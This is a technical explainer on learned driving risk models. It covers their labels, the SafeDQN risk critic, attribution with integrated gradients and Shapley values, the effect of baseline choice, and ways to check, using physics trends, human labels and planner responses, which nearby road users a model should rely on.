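# Which Inputs a Learned Driving Risk Model Relies On, and How to Check That They Make Sense

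## What a driving risk model takes in and what it predicts

A driving risk model estimates how dangerous a traffic situation is, or how dangerous a particular action would be in it. Engineers use the estimate to warn drivers, trigger braking, keep an automated car away from risky manoeuvres, or grade recorded driving. The car whose risk is being estimated is the ego vehicle, and every other road user in the scene (car, cyclist, pedestrian) is an agent. A risk estimator is a driving risk model learned from data, usually a neural network, that outputs a number or a class. The output alone doesn't show what produced it, so a risk of 0.8 may reflect the lorry braking ahead or a parked van that endangers nobody.

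Older risk measures are formulas, so anyone can see which inputs they use. The best known is time to collision, the time until two road users would meet if they kept their present motion. If a car travelling at 20 metres per second is 40 metres behind one travelling at 12, the time to collision is 40 / (20 − 12) = 5 seconds. The calculation uses only the gap and the two speeds, and anyone can check it. However, it assumes constant motion. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) notes that this assumption becomes unreliable when road users accelerate, steer or react to several vehicles at once. Learned estimators can handle more of these situations, but their calculations can't be read the way a formula can.

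### What the estimators learn to predict

A learned estimator needs a label, the outcome it learns to predict. Estimators that look alike can have quite different labels, and the label determines which inputs the estimator should rely on.

The simplest label is a crash or near-crash. *Deep Predictive Models for Collision Risk Assessment in Autonomous Driving* (Strickland, Fainekos and Ben Amor, 2017) trained an early network to predict collisions at a simulated crossing. The network received camera images and the ego vehicle's speed, position and driving commands, and the simulator recorded whether two cars collided as the label. Current models use real footage. *VAGNet* (Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan, 2026) passes dashcam video through a large pretrained video network and predicts, for every frame, the probability that an accident is coming.

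Real crashes are scarce. Li and colleagues point out that even the 100-Car study, which recorded everyday driving over millions of miles, captured few of them, and that giving each recording a single label treats the frames seconds before impact the same as the impact itself. They therefore train the network on comparisons. A frame close to impact should score higher than an earlier frame from the same event, and a dangerous event should score higher than an uneventful one. The network learns a score R for each situation such that the probability that the first of two situations is more dangerous is σ(R₁ − R₂), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The scores rank situations but are not crash probabilities, and a score of 4 does not mean twice the danger of a score of 2.

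Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, also train on collisions and near misses, but base their main label on time to collision. The label compares the time left before two vehicles' outlines overlap with the time needed to react and brake. Their model, FutureRisk, grades a drive after it has happened, so the agents' actual later movements replace the constant-motion assumption. It computes a separate risk for each agent from inputs such as relative position, velocity, heading and closing speed. It then combines the risks as 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂) and so on, so two agents with risks of 0.2 and 0.1 give a combined risk of 0.28. The model shows each agent's risk but not the reason for it.

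Other risk estimators are part of a reinforcement-learning driver, a program that learns to drive by trial and error, receiving reward for progress and cost for danger. Their label is the future cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one network, the reward critic, estimates future reward and another, the cost critic, estimates future cost. Each estimate is a discounted sum, in which later events count for less. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) uses such a pair in a motorway driver, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses one cost critic and two reward critics.

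If a car already has a planner, a risk model can predict when that planner will fail. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied end-to-end planners, which are networks that turn sensor data into a path for the ego vehicle. They froze the planner and trained a small monitor, RiskMonitor, on its internal representations of the plan and of each agent. A plan is labelled positive if it would bring the ego vehicle within 1.0 metre of where a road user really went. On held-out drives from nuScenes, a dataset of real driving, 7.4% to 8.1% of plans were positive, depending on the planner. A second version of the monitor that also receives the geometry between the plan and each agent's predicted path did much better. For the planner UniAD, it raised average precision, which summarises how many alarms are correct across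 all alarm thresholds, from 36% to 62%. An agent that the planner handles badly may deserve weight in such a monitor, even if it isn't the nearest one.

The label can also be how much risk people feel. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 141,628 ratings from 2,164 people, who watched short clips of scripted motorway encounters and rated the most dangerous moment in each. It used these ratings to reconstruct a curve of felt risk over time, then trained a neural network to predict the curve from the vehicles' motion. On events left out of training, the network's average error was 0.51 points, compared with 1.62 and 2.12 for two physics-based formulas. Because its target was the reconstructed curve, the network partly fits the reconstruction method. *Predicting Driver's Perceived Risk* (Huang, Yang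 and Hu, 2025) used real-time ratings from 20 people in a driver-in-the-loop experiment. If people fear lorries more than the crash record warrants, a model of felt risk should give lorries more weight than a crash predictor does.

### SafeDQN, a driver with a separate risk estimate

*How to Learn from Risk* (Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues, 2022) is an early study of which inputs a driving risk model relies on. It introduced SafeDQN, a reinforcement-learning driver that estimates utility and risk separately, and examined which nearby cars the risk estimate depended on.

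SafeDQN drives in a traffic simulator through six scenarios: a left turn, a right turn, a roundabout and three motorway tasks. At each step it picks from a short list of actions, which are to carry on, to change lane, or to adopt one of several target speeds between 0 and 14 metres per second. One network, Q, estimates the reward that each action will bring. Another, Q_C, estimates the cost, and Q_C is the risk estimator. The cost is about as simple as a cost can be: 1 at the step in which the ego vehicle crashes and 0 at every other step. Q_C learns to satisfy

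Q_C(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ · min Q_C(s′, a′)

where s is the current state, a the action, c the immediate cost and s′ the state that follows, and the minimum runs over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ is 0.99. A certain crash ten steps away therefore counts for 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and one a hundred steps away for about 0.37. Since a drive contains at most one crash, the correct value always lies between 0 and 1.

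Because that formula takes a minimum, Q_C measures the danger that remains after an action if the car drives as safely as possible from then on. A car that careful driving could easily avoid should therefore add little to the estimate of Q_C, even when it is close. SafeDQN does not itself drive as safely as possible, since it also chooses actions for their reward. The cost critic in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by contrast, estimates the cost of the policy the car follows. Schmidt and colleagues soften the effect of the minimum somewhat in training, where the target adds up the costs of eight steps actually driven before it switches to the minimum.

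The network takes a list of numbers as input. Five describe the ego vehicle: [x, y, v, heading, target speed]. Each agent inside a set radius adds five more: its relative position in two coordinates, its relative speed, its angle relative to the ego vehicle and its distance. The list also includes the waypoints of the current lane and the lane changes available to the car, all scaled to between −1 and 1. A person can name what each input means because the network doesn't use camera images.

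Distance can be calculated from relative position, so the network receives the same information twice and may use either one. The inputs also include the ego vehicle's absolute coordinates, which on a fixed route could let the network learn where crashes tend to happen, regardless of the traffic.

A separate risk network keeps crash risk apart from the car's other goals. The common alternative, reward shaping, subtracts a penalty for crashes from the reward and trains one network to predict the total. In SafeDQN's scenarios, the car loses 100 points for a crash and also 100 for leaving its route. If a network trained only on the total rates an action very low, an engineer can't tell from that number whether the car is about to crash or leave its route. Q_C covers only crashes, so an engineer can compare it with crash records, or trace it back to its inputs, without speed and progress mixed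 in.

The separation is incomplete because Schmidt and colleagues kept the crash penalty in the reward, so Q still includes some risk. The car also acts on a weighted combination of Q and Q_C, so a sound Q_C does not guarantee that the car drives well.

### Three questions about an estimate

An attribution traces an estimate back to the model's inputs by scoring how much each input contributed to it. For example, if Q_C is 0.30 as the ego vehicle nears a roundabout, an attribution might assign 0.22 to a car already on the roundabout, 0.05 to the car behind and 0.03 to the ego vehicle's own speed (these figures are invented). Schmidt and colleagues computed their attributions with integrated gradients, which add up the network's sensitivity to each input along a path from an all-zero input to the real one. They then summed the scores belonging to each car. An attribution describes how the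 model calculated its output at one moment and doesn't establish what causes crashes.

One can ask whether a risk estimate is accurate, which inputs produce it, and whether those are the right inputs. These questions require different evidence, and it is easy to mistake a good answer to one for a good answer to another.

Schmidt and colleagues tested the estimator's accuracy by setting a threshold on Q_C and comparing its estimates with outcomes. They measured cost recall, the share of crash-causing actions that the estimator had rated above the threshold, and cost precision, the share of actions rated above the threshold that led to a crash. For the left turn, cost recall was 0.96 and cost precision was 0.97. For plain motorway driving, cost recall was 0.86 and cost precision was 0.21, so roughly four in five actions rated above the threshold did not lead to a crash.

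Both numbers count only crashes that directly follow the action, so an alarm three steps before a crash counts as false, even though Q_C is supposed to account for later crashes. The numbers also come from the replay buffer, which stores the experience the network trains on, so they do not measure performance on unseen traffic.

A model's accuracy does not show which inputs it used to produce its estimates. Strickland and colleagues trained three versions of their network. It was right 82.0% of the time with camera images alone, 77.0% with the ego vehicle's state added, and 82.2% with both state and driving commands added. The differences were within the noise. These figures don't show whether the third version used the car's speed, and finding out would require looking inside that network.

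Judging whether the inputs are the right ones is harder, because it requires an account from outside the model of what makes a situation dangerous. Test data cannot be relied on to provide that account because of shortcuts, which are input patterns that predict the label in the training data without being a cause of danger.

In *Uncertainty-based Traffic Accident Anticipation with Spatio-Temporal Relational Learning* (2020), Bao, Yu and Kong built the Car Crash Dataset from 1,500 accident clips from YouTube and 3,000 clips of normal driving from BDD100K, a separate collection of driving video. The YouTube clips are mostly low quality and the BDD100K clips are high quality. A network trained to predict crashes from this dashcam video can therefore separate crashes from normal driving by how blurred the picture is, without using the traffic. Many models have a reported average precision above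 99% on this dataset, and Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan think video quality is the likely reason. They left the dataset out of their experiments, as their group had already done in *STAGNet* (2025).

That explanation is an inference, since they did not test it by, for instance, degrading the normal clips and checking whether the scores fell. It does have decent circumstantial support. UString, the model that Bao and colleagues published with the dataset, scores between 53.7% and 75.4% on the four other datasets in Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan's comparison, where accident and normal clips come from the same source.

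Testing on held-out clips would not reveal whether a model relies on picture quality. Bao and colleagues split one pool of 4,500 videos into 3,600 for training and 900 for testing, so picture quality gives away the label in both sets. A model that relied on it would score almost perfectly on the test. In a real car, that model would have no usable cue, because the same camera records both safe and dangerous moments.

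## Stating beforehand what the model should rely on

People can find a reason for almost any car that an attribution picks out. The car ahead might brake, the car behind might fail to stop, a parked car might pull out, and a distant one might be closing fast. A reviewer who sees the scores first will rarely find one that seems wrong, so almost any model would pass the review. Someone should therefore write down, before computing any attribution, which agents ought to matter in a given scene, which ought not to, and whether each should raise or lower the risk estimate.

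Statements about what the model should rely on have to come from outside the model. The usual sources are the physics of collisions, the judgement of human drivers, and the response of a planner, the program that chooses the ego vehicle's path. These sources don't always agree, even about ordinary cars.

### Physics: how risk should move

Physics is best at giving directions. In 2023 de Gelder, Adjenughwure and colleagues, in *PRISMA*, built a measure of the probability of hitting the car in front, using recorded traffic and simulation. They had no true risk values to compare it with, because nobody knows how to calculate risk from first principles. They therefore listed how the risk should move when one input changes. The trends for closing speed and spacing come from a 2017 comparison of safety indicators by Mullakkal-Babu and others, and the rest from research on speed, driver inattention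 and road surfaces. With everything else held fixed, the risk of hitting the car ahead should:

- rise when the ego vehicle closes on that car faster;
- rise when the ego vehicle's own speed is higher;
- rise when the driver takes longer to react;
- fall when the road offers more grip;
- fall when the gap between the two vehicles is larger.

Mullakkal-Babu and others had also listed vehicle mass, but de Gelder and colleagues left it out. They interpret the crash research as showing that the ratio between the masses of two colliding vehicles affects the danger, so a heavier ego vehicle doesn't necessarily face more danger.

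The condition "with everything else held fixed" is easy to break. To test the ego vehicle's speed alone, the car ahead has to speed up by the same amount, or the closing speed changes too. The expected rise in risk with speed also applies only to collisions with the car ahead. Driving faster makes a collision from behind less likely, so an estimator that covers all crashes may not show that rise in every scene. Some estimators also lack some of the inputs, such as SafeDQN's risk network, which receives neither reaction time nor grip, so only three of the five statements can be tested on it.

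Checking these trends requires no human labellers, and a model that broke one of them across a wide range of ordinary car-following would be hard to defend. But the trends don't determine how large a risk should be. When the ego vehicle drives at 25 metres per second, 20 metres behind a car doing 12, the time to collision is about 1.5 seconds, roughly where researchers start to call a situation unsafe. De Gelder and colleagues' measure gives a crash probability of about 14% there, but another estimator could give 60% and still follow all five trends. De Gelder and colleagues say that their check of the estimate's slope at many points supports no claim about accuracy.

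The trends also apply only when one car is following another. At a crossing, a closer or faster vehicle may have passed through before the ego vehicle arrives, so a shorter distance can mean lower risk.

### Human judgement: the CausalAgents labels

People can judge any kind of scene, including ones for which nobody has written down the physics. In the largest such effort covered here, *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), people labeled the validation part of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of traffic recorded by Waymo's automated cars. They looked for causal agents, meaning agents whose presence would change how a human drives the ego vehicle.

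Labellers watched 20-second recordings in a three-dimensional viewer and marked every car, cyclist or pedestrian that fitted the definition at any time, whether because of what it did or what it was likely to do. They were told to include an agent if they were unsure. Five people labelled each scene, and an agent counted as causal if at least one of them marked it. Roelofs and colleagues set the threshold this low because they planned to delete all the other agents and see whether forecasts of the ego vehicle's path changed, and deleting an agent that did matter would have spoiled the test.

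Even under that rule, only 13% of the agents in a scene were causal on average, and the share was below 30% in 93% of scenes. Causal agents averaged 28.4 metres from the ego vehicle, compared with 49.4 metres for all agents. Cyclists were the most likely to be causal, followed by vehicles and pedestrians. Roelofs and colleagues suspect this is because cyclists share the road with cars, while many vehicles are parked and many pedestrians are on the pavement.

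All five labellers agreed on most of the causal agents, but 24% got only one vote. I would treat those as doubtful when checking a risk model, and they can be identified because the released files record who chose which agent.

A checker can expect a clear score for agents that all five people chose and almost no score for agents that nobody chose, and leave the rest undecided.

The labels record whether an agent influenced the driver, which can happen without danger. For example, a slow car on a clear road can hold the ego vehicle back for 20 seconds without the two ever coming close to a collision. Each label also covers the whole recording, while a risk estimate applies to one moment, so an agent that matters at second 18 may correctly have no effect on the estimate at second 2. The labels are also only yes or no, so they don't give the size or direction of an effect.

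*Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (Rahimi, Luan and colleagues, 2023) raises two further problems with the labels. They miss agents that affect the ego agent indirectly, such as a pedestrian who makes a second pedestrian change course, which in turn makes the ego agent slow down. They are also assigned to each agent separately, but in simulated crowds, removing more than two agents together often changed the ego agent's behaviour even when removing any one of them alone did not. It is therefore safer to state that a particular car should not matter than that none of a group of ten should.

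### A planner's response

A planner can replace the labellers. *Agent Prioritization for Autonomous Navigation*, a 2019 paper on ranking agents by their effect on the plan, approximates an agent's influence as

influence of agent i = d(f(∅), f({i}))

where f(∅) is the plan for an empty road, f({i}) is the plan when agent i is the only one present, and d is the distance between the two plans. Thresholds on the amount of change then sort agents into most relevant, relevant and less relevant.

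This measures how large an agent's effect is as well as whether there is one, and it works at a single moment. But the result depends on how the comparison is set up. Roelofs and colleagues describe two pedestrians blocking the car's path. Removing either one leaves the plan unchanged because the other is still in the way, so both seem irrelevant. Adding each pedestrian to an empty road, as in the formula above, avoids that problem but misses any agent that matters only through its effect on others. Rahimi and colleagues instead simulate the scene with and without an agent, let the other agents react, and measure the average distance between the ego agent's two paths. This captures indirect effects, provided the simulated agents react as real ones would.

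A large change of plan doesn't always mean danger either. *Importance is in your attention* (2022) used a network's forecast of the ego vehicle's path in place of its plan, and removed agents to see how far the path moved. The shift correlated strongly with the attention weight the network had given the removed agent. In rare cases, the path moved a long way because the forecast switched to the other branch of a fork or to a lane change. An agent can therefore get a high influence score by changing which of two equally safe routes is chosen.

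If the planner and the risk estimator learned from the same data, they may share the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weak evidence.

### Finding the object that made the driver react

In *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, Li, Chan and Chen (2020) define a risk object as one that influences the driver's behaviour. They trained a network on dashcam video to predict "Go" or "Stop", where "Stop" includes yielding and swerving. For a scene in which the driver stopped, they masked out one tracked road user at a time and ran the network again. They identified the risk object as the road user whose removal produced the highest "Go" score.

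They compared the results with annotated frames from the Honda Research Institute Driving Dataset, which holds 104 hours of everyday driving. The best version found the annotated object in 92.9% of congestion frames, 49.2% of frames with a crossing vehicle, 47.1% with a parked vehicle and 35.7% with a crossing pedestrian. An object counted as found only if the predicted and annotated boxes overlapped by more than half. The method is therefore too unreliable outside congestion to serve as the standard for another model.

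The annotations are themselves biased toward nearby objects. Li, Chan and Chen explain in *DROID* (2021), their longer follow-up, that two annotators marked the closest object of the type that had caused the driver's reaction, and a third person checked that they agreed. A model that always picked the nearest car as the cause would therefore score well against these annotations, even where a car further away had made the driver stop.

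*RiskBench* (Kung, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 6,916 scenarios in the driving simulator CARLA, avoids this by choosing the hazard in advance. In the interactive scenes, a script names the hazardous road user, two people act out the encounter, and the simulator then adds other traffic that never interacts with the ego vehicle. To check whether a method has flagged the right object, RiskBench hides everything else from a planner and lets it drive. The planner crashed in 0.4% of interactive scenarios when it saw only the scripted hazard, and in 7.7% when it saw a randomly picked object instead.

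Kung and colleagues compared ten methods, including a simple rule that flags everything within 10 metres. The rule had the best overall F1 score, which combines the share of flagged objects that were real hazards with the share of real hazards flagged. It scored 53.6, compared with 48.6 for the best learned method and 33.4 for the *Who Make Drivers Stop?* method. Yet in interactive scenarios, the planner crashed 6.2% of the time when it relied on the distance rule and only 0.8% with DSA, a learned method with an F1 of 46.8. Kung and colleagues attribute this to camera-based methods detecting hazards earlier. In scenes with obstacles, the rule did better, with a crash rate of 26.4% compared with 38.5% for DSA.

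In many scenes the dangerous car is also the nearest, so a model that relies on distance alone will look sensible. Detecting this requires scenes where the dangerous car is not the nearest. Scripted hazards have another drawback. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street-scene datasets, points out that RiskBench labels only the pre-chosen hazard and overlooks any others. A model is therefore penalized for flagging a real second hazard.

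### Cars on which the standards disagree

Suppose the ego vehicle is 30 metres from a crossing and travelling at 8 metres per second, while another car approaches on the side road, 60 metres from the crossing at 15 metres per second. They would reach the crossing a quarter of a second apart, but they are still about 67 metres from each other, so a rule based on distance ignores the other car. The car-following trends don't apply either. A careful labeller would mark the other car, and a planner that forecasts its path would slow down. Some models can't respond to it, because networks such as SafeDQN's receive only agents inside a set radius. That radius is worth checking before adding the car to the list.

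A parked car two metres to the side of the ego vehicle presents the opposite difficulty. The gap is small and the closing speed equals the ego vehicle's own speed, so applying the car-following trends carelessly makes the parked car look dangerous. A planner ignores it if there is room to pass, and labellers usually would too, unless somebody seems about to pull out. But parked cars can't all go on the "should not matter" list, because the Honda test set contains 136 frames in which a driver reacted to one.

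The front car of a queue is the hardest case. If the ego vehicle follows five cars and the first one brakes, the ego vehicle may be affected a few seconds later. Roelofs and colleagues did not expect their labellers to mark more than the car directly ahead here. The first car counts as an indirect cause in a simulation where the other drivers react, but a planner that considers each car alone may give it no weight. Li, Chan and Chen note that when a queue waits at a red light, removing even the car directly ahead may not change what the driver does.

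### Must a model that departs from human judgement be wrong?

A model that contradicts the CausalAgents labels is not necessarily wrong. In a queue of cars, a model that gave weight to the first car could contradict them, because Roelofs and colleagues did not expect labellers to reason through chains of influence from one car to the next. That model might still give an earlier warning than one that relied only on the car directly ahead.

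The model's label can also justify a difference between the objects the model relies on and those a human labeller marks as causal. SafeDQN's Q_C assumes the safest possible driving from now on, so a car that the ego vehicle can easily avoid by braking should add little to Q_C. A human labeller would mark the same car as causal because the driver has to brake for it.

Still, this can become another way of excusing anything. People know things about traffic that the training data may not contain, and Roelofs and colleagues suspect that some forecasting models had learned to rely on things like the number of parked cars in a faraway car park. A reasonable rule is that a departure counts against the model until evidence from outside the attribution supports it. In a simulator, an engineer can run the scene many times with and without the disputed car and count the crashes. If the crash rate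 doesn't change, there is little justification for the model giving the car much weight. This test is much harder to arrange for a model trained on dashcam video, and the disagreement may have to stay unresolved.

### An expectation sheet for a left turn

The following scene is invented. Traffic drives on the right, and all figures assume constant speeds. The ego vehicle is turning left across an oncoming lane at 6 metres per second. Its front is 12 metres from that lane, and it has to travel 20 metres before its rear is clear, so it occupies the lane from 2.0 to 3.3 seconds from now. Oncoming car A reaches the same spot after 2.5 seconds and is past it after 3.0. The estimator predicts a crash within five seconds if the ego vehicle carries on at its current speed.

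| Agent or input | Situation | Should it matter? | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | Oncoming, 35 m from the crossing point, 14 m/s | Yes, more than any other car | Raises the estimate. Moving it back beyond about 47 m, or forward to within about 21 m, should lower the estimate |
| Car B | Oncoming, 110 m from the crossing point, 14 m/s | No, it arrives after 7.9 s | None here. Would raise the estimate if it were A's distance away |
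| Car C | Parked at the right-hand kerb, 3 m from the ego vehicle and outside its path | No | None while it stays parked |
| Car D | 10 m behind, also at 6 m/s | Hardly | Would raise the estimate if it were closing in |
| Ego vehicle's speed | 6 m/s | Yes | Highest risk between about 4 and 8 m/s, lower on either side |

Car C is the nearest and A is more than ten times as far away, so a model that relies on distance will fail this sheet. The last row shows why the car-following trends can't simply be reused here, because the ego vehicle can avoid A either by going faster and clearing the lane before A arrives or by going slower and letting A go first.

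The sheet should also list what counts as a failure. A car's score is the sum of the attributions of all the inputs that describe that car. One possible rule is that the model fails if A doesn't have the highest score, or if C's score is more than a tenth of A's. The one-tenth threshold is arbitrary, but setting it beforehand prevents anyone from adjusting it to suit the result.

The expectations need to be written separately for each label. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the ego vehicle can stop within 4.5 metres, and it is still 12 metres from the lane, so car A should add little to SafeDQN's Q_C yet. If the ego vehicle keeps going until it is 4 metres from the lane, it can no longer stop in time, and car A should then dominate Q_C as well.

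## Computing how much each nearby car counts

To compare a model with an expectation sheet, an engineer needs one number for each car. Getting that number out of a network takes five decisions:

1. Choose the output to explain, such as the risk of the action the car is about to take.
2. Choose a baseline, the reference input against which the method measures each contribution.
3. Choose a method, usually integrated gradients or Shapley values, and compute a score for every input.
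4. Group the inputs by car and combine their scores.
5. Decide whether to keep the plus and minus signs or to use only the sizes.

Any of these can change which car comes out on top, even though the network stays the same.

### Integrated gradients

An input's influence can be measured by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly, but this fails when the output has levelled off. Suppose an estimate equals an input x until x reaches 1, and stays at 1 from then on. If x is 2, the gradient is 0, although x is the only reason the estimate isn't 0. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses this example to motivate integrated gradients. A risk estimate close to its maximum probably behaves similarly, which would make the plain gradient least useful in the most dangerous scenes.

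Integrated gradients collect the gradient along the whole way from the baseline to the real input. For a model F, an input x and a baseline x′, the score of input i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input, and all the inputs move together along a straight line. In practice, a program computes the gradient at evenly spaced points along it, averages the results and multiplies each input's average by that input's change from its baseline value. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the exact value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

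The scores add up to the change in the output:

Σ IG_i = F(x) − F(x′)

Because of this property, called completeness, the scores are in units of risk. If the estimate is 0.49 for the real scene and 0.30 for the baseline, the scores add up to 0.19. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. Completeness also lets an engineer check the arithmetic by comparing the sum of the scores with the difference between the two estimates, and use more points if they don't match. This check catches only numerical errors, so it can't show whether the baseline was well chosen.

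Integrated gradients also give a score of 0 to any input that doesn't affect the model's output. They are linear, so an input's score for the sum of two outputs is the sum of its scores for each output.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the inputs are the players and the estimate is the payout. Start with no inputs known, add them one at a time, and record how much the estimate changes when input i joins. The Shapley value of input i is the average of that change over all possible orders:

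φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the model's estimate when it is given only the inputs in S. The values add up to the estimate with all the inputs minus the estimate with none.

A network can't run with some of its inputs missing, so v(S) needs a rule for filling them in. The simplest rule takes the missing values from a baseline. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls this version baseline Shapley. Other versions draw the missing values from recorded data, and researchers disagree about how to draw them.

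The number of sets doubles with each extra input. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) puts the practical limit for exact calculation at about ten inputs, and programs usually work from a sample of the sets when there are more. Six cars with five inputs each make 30 inputs and more than a billion sets. If each car counts as one player, though, there are only 64 sets, and a small network can run all of them in a moment. This also gives each car a score directly.

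Shapley values only require running the model, so they work for decision trees, which have no useful gradients.

The two methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. For example, an estimate might equal the smaller of two inputs, with values of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients give the first input all the credit because it alone determines the estimate, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan consider a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

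Each method has proofs that it is the only one satisfying certain reasonable conditions, and people often cite these proofs as a reason to trust the scores. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof for integrated gradients fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Sundararajan and Najmi similarly object that the proof for Shapley values covers the formula for dividing v but not the choice of v. Neither kind of proof determines which baseline to use.

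### One estimate, three baselines

The effect of the baseline is easiest to see in an invented estimator that is simple enough to work out by hand:

risk = a·b + 0.1c

Here a is the closeness of the car ahead, b is the speed at which the ego vehicle is closing on it, and c is the closeness of a parked car, all on a scale from 0 to 1. In the scene we want to explain, a = 0.8, b = 0.5 and c = 0.9, so the risk is 0.40 + 0.09 = 0.49.

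For this estimator, integrated gradients and baseline Shapley give the same answer. The score of a is the change in a times the average of b's values at the baseline and in the real scene. With a baseline of zero, that is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. The score of b is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and the score of c is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

| Baseline for a, b, c | Closeness of car ahead | Closing speed | Car ahead, total | Parked car |
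|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.195 | −0.195 | 0 | 0.04 |

With a baseline of 0.5 for each input, the car ahead still ranks first, by nearly the same ratio as before. But closing speed now scores exactly 0, because its real value is also 0.5. Raising b by 0.1 in this scene would still raise the risk by 0.08, while raising a by 0.1 would raise it by only 0.05. A reader who saw only the score could easily conclude that the estimator ignores closing speed.

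The last baseline also changes the ranking of the cars. In it, the car ahead is further away but closing faster, and the product a·b is also 0.40. The two scores for the car ahead cancel to 0, so the parked car ranks first. The scores correctly describe how the real scene differs from the baseline, but they give very little information about which car the estimate depends on.

### SafeDQN's output: risk summed over actions

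Integrated gradients explain one number at a time, so Schmidt and colleagues first added up SafeDQN's risk estimates for all the actions. They then applied the method with the all-zero baseline and summed the scores for each car. They reported that many of the trained drivers sensibly relied on close cars that might cross their path, but they did not compare the baseline or either sum with alternatives. The problems described below are therefore inferences from how the inputs and outputs are set up, and their size in the trained networks is unknown.

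The network returns a separate risk for each of eight actions. Suppose the ego vehicle is about to carry on in the middle lane of a motorway while a lorry drives alongside in the left lane. The network might estimate a risk of 0.90 for moving left and 0.02 for each of the other seven actions (invented figures). The total is 1.04, and 0.90 of it comes from a manoeuvre the car isn't going to make. The lorry will dominate an attribution of this total even if it has almost no effect on the risk of carrying on.

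That output may suit someone who wants a picture of the general danger around the car, but it is the wrong one for checking the left-turn sheet, which concerns the risk of continuing at the current speed.

Schmidt and colleagues mention that an expert could instead look at each action separately. This loses no information because integrated gradients are linear, so the scores for the total are the sum of the eight actions' scores. An engineer can compute and keep all eight sets, then add them up later if a single picture is useful. Subtracting one action's scores from another's also shows which car makes the first action riskier than the second.

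### What a row of zeros describes

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan recommend a baseline input that carries no signal and for which the network's output is close to zero. For a network that recognises objects, they use a black image. The natural equivalent for a risk estimator is an empty road, but an input of all zeros doesn't necessarily represent one.

SafeDQN's inputs describe each agent relative to the ego vehicle. If the scaling leaves zero at zero, a row of zeros describes a collision, with the other car in the same place as the ego vehicle and moving at the same speed. If the scaling maps the smallest possible value to −1 and the largest to 1, a scaled distance of zero means half the sensing radius, which contradicts the zeros for position. On that scaling, a zero for the ego vehicle's own speed could mean 7 metres per second. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*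 (2022) gives a general warning about all-zero baselines because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary.

Both methods give the same scores whether the inputs are in metres or feet, provided the baseline still describes the same scene. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists this among the basic properties of integrated gradients.

A collision baseline, which sets every car's distance to zero, can make a far car look more important than a near one. For example, an invented risk score might add 1 − d/50 for each car, where d is the car's distance in metres. A car 5 metres away adds 0.9 and a car 40 metres away adds 0.2. At the baseline each car adds 1, so the near car's attribution is −0.1 and the far car's is −0.8. Anyone who ignores the signs will conclude that the far car matters eight times as much. If the baseline is instead a road without either car, the attributions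 are 0.9 and 0.2.

The zero baseline may still be harmless in SafeDQN. Its network has a fixed number of inputs, so some must be filled with placeholder values when few cars are nearby. If those values are zeros, the network has learned in training that a row of zeros means no car. A quick check would be to feed the baseline to the network and read Q_C. A value near zero would at least show that the network treats the baseline as safe.

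Even then, cars appear at the wrong distances along the path to the real scene. A car that is actually 40 metres away appears at 4 metres when α is 0.1 and at 20 metres when α is 0.5, so its score includes the network's sensitivity to a much closer car.

An average scene is no better as a baseline, because averaging a car 30 metres to the left with a car 30 metres to the right puts a car on top of the ego vehicle. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) argues for computing Shapley values against many baselines from the data and then averaging the scores. Every baseline is then a scene that occurred, although most of those scenes also contain cars.

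### Taking a car out of the scene

Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, studied networks that forecast where a road user, pedestrian or basketball player will go. They reasoned that removing a neighbouring agent should give the same result as if it had never been there, so they avoided stand-in values. Zeros, averages and random values all leave some signal behind.

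The networks in Makansi and colleagues' study represent a scene as a graph, with a link from each neighbour to the agent whose path is being forecast. Cutting a link removes that neighbour. The forecast agent can't be removed this way, so they measured how much its past movement contributed by comparing it with a version of the agent standing still. They then computed Shapley values, treating each neighbour as one player.

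On recordings of basketball games, they also tried replacing each neighbour with a random player from another game. This led to the same conclusions as removing the neighbour but took more computing, because they had to average over many replacements. The two methods' results could differ more on a road, where a random car may land in the ego vehicle's path.

Removing a car has side effects too, because many of these networks average the information from all the neighbours. With four neighbours, each has a weight of a quarter, and removing one raises the others to a third. Taking out a harmless car could therefore change the output by giving a dangerous one more weight.

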